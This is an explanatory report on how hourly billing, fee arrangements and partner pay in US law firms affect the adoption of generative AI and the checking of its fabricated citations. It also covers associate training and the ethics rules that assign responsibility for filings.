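# How Hourly Billing Affects the Use and Checking of AI in Law Firms

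## How law firms charge, divide profits and review work

Law firms in the United States charge most of their business clients by the hour. Lawyers record their billable hours, the time they charge to clients, in six-minute units. The firm multiplies each lawyer's hours by that lawyer's hourly rate, and the client pays the total minus any reductions it negotiates. Since late 2022, lawyers have also had generative AI, software that writes text on request. It can finish in minutes some research and drafting that used to take a day, which leaves firms fewer hours to bill. It also sometimes cites court cases that do not exist, so a lawyer has to spend time checking its output. Who does the checking, and whether anyone pays for it, depends a good deal on how firms earn and share their money.

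### From recorded time to revenue

*How the Billable Hour Can Survive Generative AI* (Perlin, 2025) describes the usual billing process. The client agrees to a rate for each lawyer. The lawyers write down each task and the time it took, and the firm prepares an invoice from those records. The client accepts the entries or disputes them. The firm pays for rent, salaries, insurance and technology out of what it collects, and the partners who own it divide the rest.

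Law firms are not paid for all the time their lawyers record. Clients refuse to pay for entries they think unreasonable, and Choi notes in *In Defense of the Billable Hour* that many partners expect this and strike hours before sending the bill. Lawyers call these reductions write-offs, whether they happen before or after billing. The realization rate is the share of the value of recorded time that the firm bills or collects, so revenue is recorded hours times hourly rate times realization rate.

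Suppose an associate (a salaried lawyer who is not a partner) spends ten hours on a brief at $600 an hour, for a recorded value of $6,000. Thomson Reuters' *2026 Report on the State of the US Legal Market*, which draws on the accounts of 184 firms, puts average realization for associates at 85.6%, so the firm can expect to collect about $5,136. If AI cuts the work to five hours and nothing else changes, the firm can expect about $2,568.

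The effect of AI on a firm's revenue depends on which hours it saves. Of the original ten, the client in effect paid for about eight and a half. If a tool removes only the unpaid hour and a half, the firm loses no revenue. Thomson Reuters, which sells legal software, gives this as one reason firms have kept hiring associates while buying AI. If the tool saves more time than that, the firm has to find other work or raise its price. Collecting the same $5,136 from five hours would take a rate of $1,200 an hour, and Thomson Reuters doubts that clients are ready to pay $2,000 an hour for associates, even when one hour replaces ten. The firm also can't keep charging for ten hours, because ABA Formal Opinion 512, the American Bar Association's 2024 guidance on generative AI, requires lawyers who bill by the hour to charge only for the time they actually spent.

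Perlin, a law professor at Georgetown, uses the same arithmetic to dispute the common prediction that AI will end hourly billing. Hours are only one factor in profit, and a firm can make up for fewer hours with higher rates, smaller write-offs or lower expenses. The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't show how far rates can rise before clients balk.

Firms measure realization against different bases. Thomson Reuters' figure of 90.3% for lawyers of all ranks compares the money collected with the rate the client negotiated. The share would be lower against the firm's standard rate, because the negotiated discount would also count as a loss.

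### Hours targets and leverage

Many firms set each associate an annual target of billable hours, and some pay a bonus for reaching it. The National Association for Law Placement (NALP) collects these targets from employers, and its *Update on Associate Hours Worked* gives an average of 1,892 hours for 2015–16, and 1,930 at firms with more than 700 lawyers. These figures are old but more reliable than some others. *Bill, Baby, Bill* (Pardau, 2014) cites NALP for an average requirement of 2,208 hours at the largest firms, but NALP (2012) gave 1,918. The higher number appears to be the total hours that associates worked.

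Lawyers work more hours than they bill because much of their day can't be charged to a client. The utilization rate is the share of the working day that a lawyer records as billable. Pardau quotes Steven Harper, a former partner at Kirkland & Ellis, who estimated that honestly billing forty hours typically takes fifty hours of work, a utilization rate of 80%. Time spent learning an AI tool is normally not billable. Unless the firm credits that time toward the billable-hour target, an associate who spends a week learning the software has to make up a week of billable work.

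Partners benefit from busy associates through leverage, the number of salaried lawyers per partner. In Perlin's example, an associate costs the firm $200,000 a year and brings in $400,000, and the difference goes first to the firm's other expenses and then to the partners. The salary stays the same when the hours fall, so if AI cut this associate's billings by a quarter, to $300,000, the surplus would drop by half, to $100,000. Salaries at the largest firms are now well above Perlin's figure. Henderson (2026) reports in *BigLaw boosts bonuses, pay for associates creating new market rate* that they range from $235,000 for first-year lawyers to $455,000 for senior associates, plus bonuses.

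Large firms do not seem to expect that loss. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Law Firms' Business Models*, from the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession, draws on interviews with chief operating officers and partners at ten of the Am Law 100, the hundred highest-earning US firms. In high-volume litigation, one system for answering complaints had cut associate time from sixteen hours to three or four minutes. Yet none of the ten firms expected to need fewer lawyers, and the prevailing view was that total hours would hold steady or grow as lawyers moved to analysis and strategy. The interviewees have good reason to hope these forecasts are right.

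### How partners share the profit

Only equity partners, who own the firm, share its profit. Associates, staff attorneys and "non-equity" partners earn salaries, sometimes with a bonus for hours or for bringing in work. Under lockstep, the older system for paying equity partners, those who joined the partnership in the same year move up the pay scale together, whatever they bill. Perlin describes lockstep as far less common today. Rubino (2026), in *Biglaw's Lockstep Partner Compensation Is Dying*, attributes its decline to the market for partners who move between firms.

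Most large and mid-sized firms divide profits using a formula or a committee. Origination usually weighs heavily. FindLaw, a legal information site, defines it as the credit a lawyer receives for bringing a client or matter to the firm, and reports average originations of about $3.5 million per partner in 2024. A partner's own billable hours also count, but less. According to the ABA Journal, a 2024 survey by the recruiters Major, Lindsey & Africa found that average partner pay at larger firms had risen 26% in two years, to $1.4 million. Pay rose mostly because originations rose by the same percentage, while partners' hours were only 2% above their 2014 level. Law360's *Pay Up, Hours Down For BigLaw Partners* reports that average pay rose another 10% between 2023 and 2025 as hours fell by about 4%.

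Partner pay is thus no longer closely tied to the hours partners record themselves, but it still depends partly on time, because most of the revenue a partner originates comes from hours that other people record. A partner paid on origination has reason to protect the size of the bill, but also to accept a smaller one if a cheaper service keeps the client. An associate with an hours target has to replace every hour saved with other billable work.

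### How hourly billing became standard

Lawyers recorded their hours long before they billed by them. Reginald Heber Smith began tracking hours at the Boston Legal Aid Society in 1913 to cope with about 2,000 cases a year, and later took the practice to the firm of Hale and Dorr. *Reginald Heber Smith and the Birth of the Billable Hour* (2010), a history published by Hale and Dorr's successor, WilmerHale, describes the timesheet as at first only an internal tool for planning and budgeting. Most lawyers then charged fixed fees, took a percentage of winnings or billed a single sum for "professional services rendered". State bar associations published minimum fees and could discipline lawyers who charged less.

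In 1958 an ABA pamphlet urged lawyers to keep better time records to earn more, and suggested a target of 1,300 billable hours a year. In 1975 the Supreme Court held in *Goldfarb v. Virginia State Bar* that minimum fee schedules violated antitrust law. Choi dates the general switch to hourly billing to the 1970s, as does *How law firms ended up with the billable hour model* (Jones, 2025). Thomson Reuters' claim that hourly billing has dominated since the 1950s matches the ABA's campaign better than most firms' practice at the time. Pardau writes that by the 1980s firms commonly required 1,750 to 1,800 hours a year, and according to Jones they had come to judge lawyers, clients and whole practices by billable hours.

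Scholars disagree about why firms moved to hourly billing. *Time and Money* (1999), a law review article, traces the change to the federal court rules of 1938, which widened discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over evidence. Costs became hard to predict, and lawyers no longer wanted the risk of a fixed price. Choi points instead to companies' own legal departments, which grew quickly in the 1970s and wanted itemized bills to monitor and compare outside firms. Choi's explanation fits the date better, since the 1938 rules came three decades before the change. Both causes may have contributed.

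Hourly billing still covers most corporate legal work. Thomson Reuters finds that 90% of legal spending is billed at standard hourly rates, based on data from Legal Tracker, its billing system for corporate legal departments. LexisNexis' *2026 Trends Report* (2026), which draws on invoices in a rival system, puts the average use of alternative fees, meaning any fee not based on time, at 8.3% for work done in 2025. Alternative fees are more common in some areas, covering 27% of employment matters and 22% of intellectual property matters. The Harvard estimate is less precise, with hourly billing in 80% or more of fee arrangements. All of these figures describe business clients. A person who wants a will or sues over an injury usually pays in some other way.

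Three arrangements account for much of the rest:

- A **fixed fee** is a price agreed in advance for a matter or a stage of it, whatever time the work takes.
- Under a **capped fee** the firm bills by the hour up to a ceiling and absorbs any time beyond it.
- A **contingency fee** depends on the result, typically as a percentage of what the client recovers, and the lawyer may earn nothing if the client loses.

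The Association of Corporate Counsel's *2025 Law Department Management Benchmarking Report* (2025) found that hourly rates still dominate. Lexpert, a Canadian legal publication, highlights the survey's finding that companies are making more use of fixed fees in intellectual property and capped fees in litigation and mergers. Even under a fixed fee, a firm's pay may still depend on the hours it records. Perlin describes "shadow billing", in which the client agrees to a flat price, asks for the time records anyway, and then expects to pay whichever figure is lower.

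### Who checks a court filing

Several people usually work on a brief before it is filed. An associate researches the law and writes the draft, perhaps with a paralegal who checks the form of the citations. A supervising partner, who may know the client and the strategy better than the cases, edits it. The same partner or a senior associate may then sign it. If the firm's lawyers are not admitted to the court hearing the case, the client also needs local counsel, a member of that court's bar who sponsors them and often signs and files their papers. Local counsel may see the draft only shortly before the deadline and have a budget for only an hour or two of reading.

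In federal civil cases, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires at least one lawyer of record to sign every pleading, motion and similar paper. By filing it, that lawyer certifies that, to the best of their knowledge after an inquiry reasonable in the circumstances, the paper has no improper purpose, its legal arguments rest on existing law or a serious case for changing it, and its factual claims have evidence behind them or probably will. This certification covers the whole document, whoever wrote it. State courts have similar rules.

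Any of these people could catch a false citation, but each may assume that someone before them looked up the cases. The time they spend reading also appears on the bill. A client who sees three lawyers charging for the same twenty pages may call it duplication, and the firm may then write off those hours, even though the review protected the firm.

### What generative AI changes

Lawyers use generative AI mostly for research and drafting. It finds cases, summarizes decisions, proposes arguments and writes first drafts. It runs on a language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next. American case citations follow a rigid format that includes two party names, a volume number, an abbreviation for a published series of decisions, a page, a court and a year. A model trained on huge numbers of them can produce a correctly formatted citation to a case that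 does not exist, because predicting likely text is different from looking up a record. Content made up in this way is called a hallucination, a term that also covers an invented quotation from a real case.

Legal research products reduce the problem by first searching a database of court decisions and then having the model write from the results. Newer ones work as agents, running several searches and opening the cases before citing them. Errors persist, at rates that vary with the tool and the task. Some are harder to spot than a nonexistent case. For example, a draft may cite a real decision for a point the court never decided, or cite a decision that a later court overruled.

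Verification, or checking AI output against its sources, therefore involves two different jobs. Confirming that a case exists takes seconds in a legal database, and software can do it. Confirming that the case supports the sentence citing it requires someone who understands the argument to read the decision, which can use up a fair part of the time the AI saved. Somebody has to decide whether to do this reading, whether to record it and whether to charge the client for it.

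Hourly billing could affect the use and checking of AI in four ways, each of which needs its own evidence. It could slow adoption, because firms hold back tools that shrink their bills. It could lead firms to use AI for work that clients were not paying for anyway and avoid it for the rest. It could lead lawyers to hide their use of AI, because they would rather not tell a client how little time a task took. It could also change who checks the output, or whether anyone does.

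## What economic theory predicts about billing, AI and checking

A client who hires a law firm usually can't tell how much work the job needed. A motion may take twenty hours because the law is unsettled, because the associate is slow, or because the firm had nothing else for the associate to do that week. In each case the client receives the same motion and invoice. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) pays another (the agent) who knows more about the work and has somewhat different interests.

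How a firm charges affects how it can gain from the client's ignorance. Under hourly billing, the client pays for every extra hour, whether or not it was needed. Under a fixed fee, the client pays the same amount however long the work takes, so the firm does better by finishing quickly, and the client risks the firm leaving something out. Choi, who defends hourly billing, accepts that it encourages thoroughness and discourages efficiency. Both effects matter more with generative AI, which speeds up drafting but requires more checking.

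### How fees affect lawyers' effort

*Lawyers' Choice* (Johnson, 1980) compared real lawyers with an imaginary "alter ego" who cares only about the client's interest. The alter ego keeps working only as long as the next hour adds more to the client's expected result than it costs. Suppose $2,000 of work has produced a settlement offer of $10,000. The alter ego carries on if another $5,000 of work would probably raise the offer to $25,000, but advises the client to settle if it would raise the offer only to $12,000.

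A firm that bills by the hour and wants to maximize profit will go past that point, because it hires associates at what Johnson calls "wholesale" prices and sells their time at "retail". Johnson gives two reasons why such a firm often keeps working on a case instead of moving its lawyers to another client. Many firms can't attract enough work at their usual rates, and they would rather do more on their existing cases than cut their prices. A new client also brings unpaid start-up costs, so the fiftieth hour on an old case can earn more than the first hour on a new one. The firm can keep adding hours until the client would refuse to pay or would not come back, and Johnson thinks that limit is loose. One law firm sent a corporate client a single line each year for "services performed", with a total of $985,000.

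That story is dated, because clients now get itemized bills. These show what a lawyer did and how long it took, but a client also needs to know how long it should have taken. Johnson points out that learning this would require experienced in-house lawyers to study the case in detail, and that the firm could explain most excess work as bad luck or an honest misjudgment.

Contingency fees, by contrast, encourage lawyers to spend fewer hours on a case. In Johnson's example, a lawyer who takes 25% of the recovery can settle a case for $10,000 after five hours and earn $2,500, or $500 an hour. Another 45 hours would double the settlement and raise the client's share from $7,500 to $15,000. But the lawyer would earn only another $2,500 for those hours, less than $60 an hour, so a lawyer with better-paid work available will want to settle early.

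Johnson treats hourly and per-task charges as a single category and so doesn't analyze fixed fees separately. Like a contingent-fee lawyer, a lawyer on a fixed fee earns nothing for extra hours, but is paid the same even if the result is bad. The temptation to stop early therefore seems stronger under a fixed fee than under a contingent fee, though Johnson doesn't draw that conclusion.

Kritzer, Felstiner and colleagues (1985), in *The Impact of Fee Arrangement on Lawyer Effort*, tested part of this argument. They interviewed lawyers about randomly selected cases from twelve state and federal courts, and compared 371 who charged by the hour with 267 who worked on contingency. They used thirty variables, including the amount at stake, the complexity of the case and the other side's filings, to estimate how long each kind of lawyer would spend on the same case. On an average case, the estimates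 were about 50 hours for hourly lawyers and 46 for contingent-fee lawyers. On a typical $6,000 case, contingent-fee lawyers spent seven hours less, or nearly 22%. In larger cases there was no significant difference, and contingent-fee lawyers may have worked longer.

Hourly lawyers who said they would spend extra time polishing a document put more hours into their cases, while contingent-fee lawyers who said the same did not. Each brief from the other side added about nine hours to an hourly lawyer's work and about four to a contingent-fee lawyer's, although part of this gap may reflect which side the lawyers were on. Polishing documents and answering briefs are similar to checking citations, so this is some evidence that the type of fee affects careful work as well as total hours.

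Fixed fees were too rare in the study to analyze, and the results can't show whether hourly lawyers did too much, contingent-fee lawyers did too little, or both. Kritzer and colleagues also object to the assumption that lawyers respond only to money, since professional standards and a sense of duty to the client weaken the financial incentives. Calculations that leave those out, like the ones below, probably exaggerate the effect of the fee.

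### A 20-hour task with and without AI

Suppose an associate needs 20 hours to research and write a brief, and the client pays $500 an hour, so the firm bills $10,000. With AI, the associate needs 8 hours, 4 to instruct the software and edit the draft and 4 to verify it, mostly by reading the cited cases. These figures are invented, and the calculations extend Johnson's reasoning to a situation that none of the authors above studied. The calculations ignore write-offs and the price of the software.

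Under hourly billing, the firm's revenue from the brief falls from $10,000 to $4,000. It recovers the missing $6,000 only if it sells all 12 freed hours or raises its rate to $1,250 an hour. If it sells half of the freed hours at the old rate, it is $3,000 worse off. So at an unchanged rate the firm never gains from the software, and once it pays for a license it loses a little even if it sells every freed hour. It might still buy the software to keep the client, but it has no reason to hurry.

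A firm that charges a fixed $10,000 collects the same amount as before and has 12 hours free for other work, worth up to another $6,000. Some hybrid fees remove this gain. If the firm bills by the hour with a $10,000 cap, the client pays only $4,000. The client also pays $4,000 under a flat $10,000 fee that lets them ask for the time records and pay for the hours worked if that comes to less.

Harrington's *Show Me the Incentives* makes the hourly billing half of this argument from a practitioner's point of view. For a partner with an established practice, the risks of AI (a false citation, an embarrassed client, an angry judge) are immediate, and the gains are later and less certain. Many firms also had strong demand and healthy profits in 2025, so the case for changing looked weak to the people inside them.

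### Who pays for verification

If the associate skips the 4 hours of verification, the hourly firm bills 4 hours instead of 8 and loses $2,000. If it can sell those hours to another client, it only recovers the $2,000, and it has filed a brief that nobody checked. On these assumptions, an hourly firm never profits from skipping the check, because the client pays for the checking time.

The fixed-fee firm collects $10,000 whether or not it checks the draft, and skipping the check saves 4 hours that it can sell elsewhere for $2,000. But the firm risks being caught, which happens if the draft contains a false citation that the check would have removed and someone finds it after filing. If being caught costs the firm $50,000 in sanctions, refunds and lost business, skipping the check is profitable whenever the chance of being caught is below 4%, since 4% of $50,000 is $2,000. A lawyer who expects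 to be caught on one unchecked brief in fifty therefore has a financial reason to stop checking. Over fifty briefs, that lawyer saves 200 hours, worth $100,000, and expects to lose $50,000.

A firm profits from skipping the check when the chance of being caught is below *h* × (*v* − *b*) / *L*, where *h* is the hours of checking, *v* is what the firm could earn from each hour elsewhere, *b* is what it collects for each hour of checking, and *L* is its loss if caught. For the hourly firm, *v* and *b* are both $500, so the threshold is zero. For the fixed-fee firm, *b* is zero and the threshold is 4%.

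The threshold leaves out the client's losses. If a false citation would also cost the client $150,000 that it can't recover from the firm, the total loss is $200,000, and the $2,000 check is worthwhile whenever the chance of being caught is above 1%. Between 1% and 4%, the fixed-fee firm skips a check that would make it and the client better off together. Hourly billing can instead lead to too much checking. If the chance is 0.1%, the check prevents an expected loss of only $200, but an hourly firm still has reason to do it and charge $2,000. This is Johnson's overinvestment, though a client worried about fake cases may not mind it.

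Hourly lawyers can still be tempted to skip the check when they are short of time. Johnson notes that even the largest firms have busy periods when they can't do everything their cases need before the court's deadlines. At those times, *v* in the formula rises. An associate with a second brief due the same night may value each hour at $1,000 while the client pays $500 for it, which raises the threshold back to 4%. Johnson expects firms in this position to cut corners on clients who are unlikely to return and on cases that won't attract new business.

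### When the client refuses to pay for checking

A client may argue that the firm should pay for checking because it chose a tool that produces fabrications. If the client pays for none of the checking, the hourly firm collects $2,000 for the 4 hours of drafting whether or not it checks, so its threshold becomes 4%, the same as the fixed-fee firm's. If the client pays for half of the checking, the threshold is 2%.

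Refusing to pay for checking also affects whether the firm uses AI. A busy firm that can sell every freed hour earns $10,000 for 20 hours of work without AI. With AI and an unpaid check, it earns $2,000 for the brief and $6,000 for the 12 freed hours, or $8,000 in total. With AI and no check, it earns $10,000 minus the expected cost of being caught. The firm therefore does best by not using AI. If it has to use AI because the client insists or a competitor uses it, it has reason to skip the check.

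In the original 20 hours the associate also read the cases, and the client paid for that reading as research. The reading stops being billable only when it is done at the end of the job and called verification. A firm could still bill for it by describing it as research on the invoice. That may be accurate, since reading a case to confirm a citation is legal research, but it also hides from the client that AI wrote the draft.

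### Contingency fees

Suppose the same brief supports a claim with an expected recovery of $30,000, of which the firm takes a third. Its expected fee is $10,000, with or without AI. Like the fixed-fee firm, it keeps the 12 saved hours, so it gains from using the software. It also saves 4 hours if it skips verification. But if a false citation defeats the claim, the firm loses its $10,000 fee on top of the $50,000, so skipping verification is profitable only if the chance of being caught is below about 3.3%.

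The contingent fee lowers the threshold more in larger cases. With an expected recovery of $300,000, the firm could lose a $100,000 fee as well as the $50,000, and the threshold falls to about 1.3%. For a $6,000 claim, the threshold is 3.8%, almost the same as under a fixed fee. Kritzer and colleagues found a similar pattern in hours, with contingent-fee lawyers economizing on small cases and working at least as hard on big ones. The client still bears two-thirds of the lost recovery, so the firm's threshold is still higher than the client would like.

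| Fee | Firm collects: no AI, 20 hours | AI with check, 8 hours | AI without check, 4 hours | Skipping the check pays if the chance of being caught is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly | $10,000 | $4,000 | $2,000 | Never pays |
| Hourly, client won't pay for checking | $10,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 | 4% |
| Fixed | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | 4% |
| One-third contingency, $30,000 expected recovery | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | 3.3% |

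The amounts cover this brief only. The thresholds assume that the firm can sell the 4 saved hours at $500 each.

### The incentive to conceal

The client in the example sees a finished brief and a number of hours, but can't see whether the brief took 8 hours or 20. The firm earns $4,000 if it records 8 hours and $10,000 if it records 20. Billing for the 12 hours that nobody worked would be fraud and would break the rule in ABA Formal Opinion 512, but the firm could keep part of the $6,000 difference in less blatant ways. For example, the associate could spend six of the freed hours on further research of doubtful value and bill 14 hours, all of them worked. Johnson's point about monitoring applies here, because few clients could show that the extra research was unnecessary.

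Some of that extra work will be worth having. When an hour of research produces more for the same price, even the alter ego lawyer does more research. This makes the padding harder for outsiders to identify, and perhaps also for the lawyer doing it.

A firm can also bill honestly and say nothing about AI. Once a client learns that a brief takes 8 hours, it will expect 8 hours next time, from this firm and every other. If the firm writes ten such briefs a year for that client, the old expectation is worth up to $60,000 a year, but it is worth that much only if the firm keeps billing close to the old level. If the firm records its real hours, the client will learn from the first invoice that briefs now take less time, unless it attributes the low bill to an easy case.

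Firms that charge fixed fees still have a motive to hide how few hours the work took. A client that agreed to $10,000 because it believed the work took about 20 hours would ask for a lower price at renewal if it knew the real figure. But a fixed-fee firm can keep quiet without falsifying anything, because it has no hours to report. The motive is probably weakest under a contingency fee, because the fee is a share of the recovery and clients don't usually negotiate it by counting hours.

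### Demand, rates, competition and reputation

The results depend heavily on whether the firm can sell its freed hours, which the example assumes in places. If a fixed-fee firm has no other work, the 4 hours saved by skipping verification are worth nothing to it, because it pays the associate's salary regardless. Any chance of being caught then justifies checking. If the firm has a queue of similar briefs, it earns $1,250 for each hour it works, so the 4 hours are worth $5,000 and checking is worthwhile only if the chance of being caught is above 10%. As AI speeds up a busy fixed-fee firm's work, the firm earns more per hour, so checking becomes more expensive.

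Whether AI hurts an hourly firm depends on whether the firm has enough other work to fill the hours AI saves. Johnson thought many firms were short of work, while the managers in the Harvard interviews expected total hours to hold steady or grow. AI may create some of that work, since the brief now costs $4,000 instead of $10,000 and clients may order more of them. They would have to order two and a half times as many to fill the original 20 hours. Market data could show whether they do, and *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) compares billable hours with AI's ability in different practice areas.

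As Perlin argues, higher rates can make up for lost hours, and a rise to $800 an hour would recover $2,400 of the missing $6,000. Perlin also recalls that commentators predicted in 1989 and again in 1998 that technology would push lawyers away from hourly billing, and that hourly billing outlasted both predictions. But higher rates make checking more expensive for the client. At $1,250 an hour, which would recover the full $6,000, the 4-hour check costs $5,000, half of the bill. A client who accepted $2,000 for checking might well refuse to pay that, and skipping the check would then be profitable for the firm again.

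Competition speeds up adoption. If a rival offers the brief for $4,000, the hourly firm that still takes 20 hours risks losing the work. Suppose it can sell half of whatever hours it has free. It then earns $7,000 if it adopts AI and $5,000 if it loses the client, so it does better to adopt AI once it thinks the chance of losing the client is above 60%. Harrington expects this pressure to come from clients and from new firms, built around AI, that offer flat fees for particular kinds of work. Johnson doubted that competition among lawyers was strong, because entry is restricted and clients struggle to judge quality. Price competition was also new when Johnson wrote, as the Supreme Court had recently struck down minimum fee schedules and bans on advertising.

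Price competition may discourage checking. At $500 an hour, a fixed-fee firm that verifies needs $4,000 to cover its 8 hours. A firm that doesn't verify needs $2,000 for its time, plus $500 to cover the risk of being caught if it puts that risk at 1%. It can bid $2,500 and win the work, because the client can't tell from the two bids which firm will read the cases. Clients would have to ask for proof of verification, or buy verification separately, to stop the cheaper firm from driving out the careful one.

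The main opposing incentive is reputation, which changes the $50,000 figure. For a well-known firm with long-standing clients, a fake citation reported in the newspapers might cost $500,000, which lowers the threshold to 0.4%. For a lawyer with one-time clients and little reputation to lose, the cost might be $10,000 and the threshold 20%. The chance of being caught also varies by document. An opposing lawyer reads a brief hoping to find mistakes, while an internal memo or a contract may sit unread for years. On this reasoning, the least-checked AI work should be in documents that no opponent is searching for mistakes, and counts of faulty court filings would miss most of it.

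### Partners and associates want different things

The analysis so far has simplified by treating the firm as a single decision-maker. *Sharing Among the Human Capitalists* (Gilson, Mnookin and Pashigian, 1985) is the classic economic study of how partners divide profits. Sharing by seniority protects partners from a bad year in their own specialty, but weakens each partner's reason to work hard, since the others get most of the benefit. Paying partners for their individual results restores that incentive, but also leads them to concentrate on whatever the formula measures.

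The same trade-off applies to checking. If 50 partners share the firm's profits and losses equally, the partner in charge of an unchecked brief gets $40 of the $2,000 saved and bears $1,000 of a $50,000 loss. That partner still gains from skipping the check only if the chance of being caught is below 4%. If the firm instead credits the partner with 20% of what the matter earns but still spreads losses equally, the partner gains $400 and risks $1,000, and the threshold rises to 40%. A pay system that credits gains to individuals and spreads losses across the partnership therefore weakens the reason to check. No firm's formula is as crude as this, though, and a partner who signs a bad filing also suffers personally in ways that colleagues don't share.

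Associates' incentives can conflict with the firm's. Under a fixed fee, the firm gains when a brief takes 8 hours instead of 20, but an associate with an hours target gets credit for 12 fewer hours. After ten such briefs, the associate has 120 hours to replace, more than three weeks of billing at the average target reported by NALP. The partner wants the associate to use the software, while the associate would rather not use it, or would rather the partner didn't know. Under hourly billing, a partner who fears a complaint may write off the 4 hours of verification. If the target counts only hours billed to the client, the associate gets no credit for that work.

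Firms have traditionally relied on the prospect of promotion to keep associates careful when no one is watching. Galanter and Palay's *Tournament of Lawyers* describes the large firm as a contest in which associates compete to become partners. Partners have more clients and expertise than they have time to use, so they share the excess with associates, and the chance of partnership gives associates a reason to be trustworthy. An associate competing for partnership has far more than 4 hours of work to lose from a fake citation. Kordana's *Law Firms and Associate Careers* objects that firms don't promote a fixed share of each class, which the theory requires, and that many associates may not be competing at all. Those who come for a few years of training and then leave have less reason to do unpaid checking.

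Law firms can also have more juniors than they can supervise. *How Green Was My Valley*, a study of Silicon Valley law firms during the dot-com boom, found departments with more associates than the firm could monitor, mentor and train. AI could recreate that problem without any hiring, because an associate who drafts in 4 hours what used to take 20 can send a partner several times as many pages to review.

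### Who will do the checking later

Besides letting firms mark up associates' time, leverage can make lawyers more productive. Garicano and Hubbard (2016), in *The Returns to Knowledge Hierarchies*, estimate that working in hierarchies, where experts use other people's time to apply what they know, raises US lawyers' productivity by at least 30%. But hierarchies need a supply of experts, and most experts started as juniors doing the kind of research that AI now does.

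Garicano and Rayo, in *Training in the Age of AI*, model the training of juniors as an exchange. Juniors can't afford to buy their training, so in return they do routine work that is worth more than their wages. AI takes over some of that work, which leaves juniors with less to offer, but it also makes trained lawyers more productive and so worth more to the firm. The outcome depends on what they call the expertise leverage ratio, which is the output of a fully trained person divided by that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above *e*, about 2.72, training is guaranteed to be at least as profitable as before AI.

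A simplified reconstruction shows where *e* comes from. Suppose a trained lawyer produces work worth *X* a year. Suppose also that a trainee can leave at any moment and earn the full value of what they can produce at that point, and that the senior lawyer keeps all of the trainee's output until training ends. The senior then has to pass on knowledge gradually, so that staying is always worth at least as much to the trainee as leaving. If training lasts *T* years and people discount the future at a rate *r*, the trainee must start at an output of *X* × *e*^(−*rT*) a year and climb to *X*. The senior's total gain, discounted to the start, is *T* × *X* × *e*^(−*rT*).

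Longer training gives the senior more years of cheap work, but the trainee has to start from a lower level. The senior gains most when the training time *T* equals 1/*r*, which is eight years at a discount rate of 12.5%. The trainee's starting output is then *X* divided by *e*, or about 37% of a trained lawyer's. If AI alone can't yet match that level, the arrangement doesn't change. If it can, the first years of a trainee's work lose their value, so training has to start at a higher level and finish sooner, and the senior has less knowledge left to sell.

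Suppose a trained lawyer using AI produces $900,000 of work a year, and AI alone matches a junior who produces $300,000. The ratio is 3, which is high enough for the firm to keep training juniors. If AI improves until it matches a junior who produces $450,000, while the trained lawyer's output stays the same, the ratio falls to 2 and the firm has less reason to hire juniors. Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) applies the model to a law firm. Junior associates start on harder work at higher rates and finish their training sooner, so they bring the partners less profit over the whole training period, unless AI raises a trained associate's output enough to compensate.

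A shortage of trained lawyers would eventually leave too few people able to tell when a real case doesn't support the argument it is cited for. The shortage wouldn't show up in a firm's accounts for years, and the firm that pays for the training may not benefit from it. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* describes how a competitor can hire an associate away after five years and get the value of the training. Firms used to accept that risk because juniors billed 2,000 hours a year in the meantime. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) adds that technology changes which experts novices learn from, which affects how much expertise survives into the next generation.

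Rayo suggests that trainees could repay their employers by accepting lower pay for longer, that governments could subsidize training, or that universities could teach more before graduates start work. Rayo prefers more university teaching because the other two options put a heavy cost on trainees or taxpayers. The 4 hours of verification may give law firms a cheaper way to train associates. An associate who reads every cited case to see whether it supports the argument is learning to do what the partner does. A client who pays for those hours covers part of the cost of training. If the client won't pay, the firm has to decide whether a safer brief now and a better reviewer in several years are together worth $2,000.

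## What ethics opinions and court rules require

Professional rules forbid some choices that would otherwise be profitable. A lawyer who bills for hours nobody worked, or files a brief nobody checked, can lose a license as well as a client. The rules come from bodies with different powers. The ABA, a voluntary national group, publishes Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which bind no one until a state adopts them, usually through its highest court and often with changes. Bar associations also publish formal ethics opinions, which explain how they interpret the conduct rules for a particular practice. Most of these opinions are advisory, but a state can adopt one. In January 1994, the Alabama State Bar's *Guidelines for billing by lawyers for professional fees, disbursements, and other expenses* (1994) incorporated the ABA's entire opinion on billing, six weeks after the ABA issued it. A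 court's rules bind anyone who files a paper in that court.

Ethics opinions and court rules set out what lawyers may do, but they are not evidence of what lawyers actually do. A bar that repeats an old ban may be reacting to widespread breaches or only to a new technology.

### Who has to check

Model Rule 1.1 requires lawyers to be competent. In 2012 the ABA amended the rule's Comment 8 so that keeping up with the law includes keeping up with "the benefits and risks associated with relevant technology". LawSites' *40 States, D.C. and P.R. Have Adopted the Duty of Technology Competence* reports how many jurisdictions have adopted this duty. A lawyer who doesn't know that a chatbot can invent cases isn't keeping up with the risks, and one who refuses to look at AI at all may not be keeping up with the benefits. The comment requires lawyers to know about technology but not to use it. However,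 the ABA's ethics committee said in Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, that lawyers might eventually have to use AI tools to do some tasks competently.

Other rules assign responsibility to particular people.

| Rule | Who answers | For what |
|---|---|---|
| Model Rule 1.1 | Each lawyer on the matter | Understanding the tool and checking its output well enough to do competent work |
| Model Rule 3.3 | The lawyer who addresses the court | Not knowingly making a false statement of fact or law, and correcting one already made |
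| Model Rule 5.1(a) | Partners and other managers | Reasonable efforts to put firm-wide measures in place, such as policies |
| Model Rule 5.1(b) | A lawyer who directly supervises another | Reasonable efforts to see that the other lawyer follows the rules |
| Model Rule 5.2 | A junior lawyer | Their own conduct, even under orders, unless the supervisor reasonably settled a debatable question |
| Model Rule 5.3 | Managers and supervisors | Similar efforts for paralegals, other staff and outside vendors |
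| Federal Rule 11 | The signing lawyer and, normally, the firm | A reasonable inquiry before filing |

A supervising partner can satisfy Rule 5.1(b) without opening any of the cited cases if they had good reason to trust the associate's checking. Rule 5.1(c) makes the partner responsible for the associate's own violation only in narrower circumstances, such as when the partner ordered it, or learned of it in time to limit the damage and did nothing. A partner who never asks whether the associate used AI therefore avoids liability under Rule 5.1(c), but failing to ask may itself breach Rule 5.1(b).

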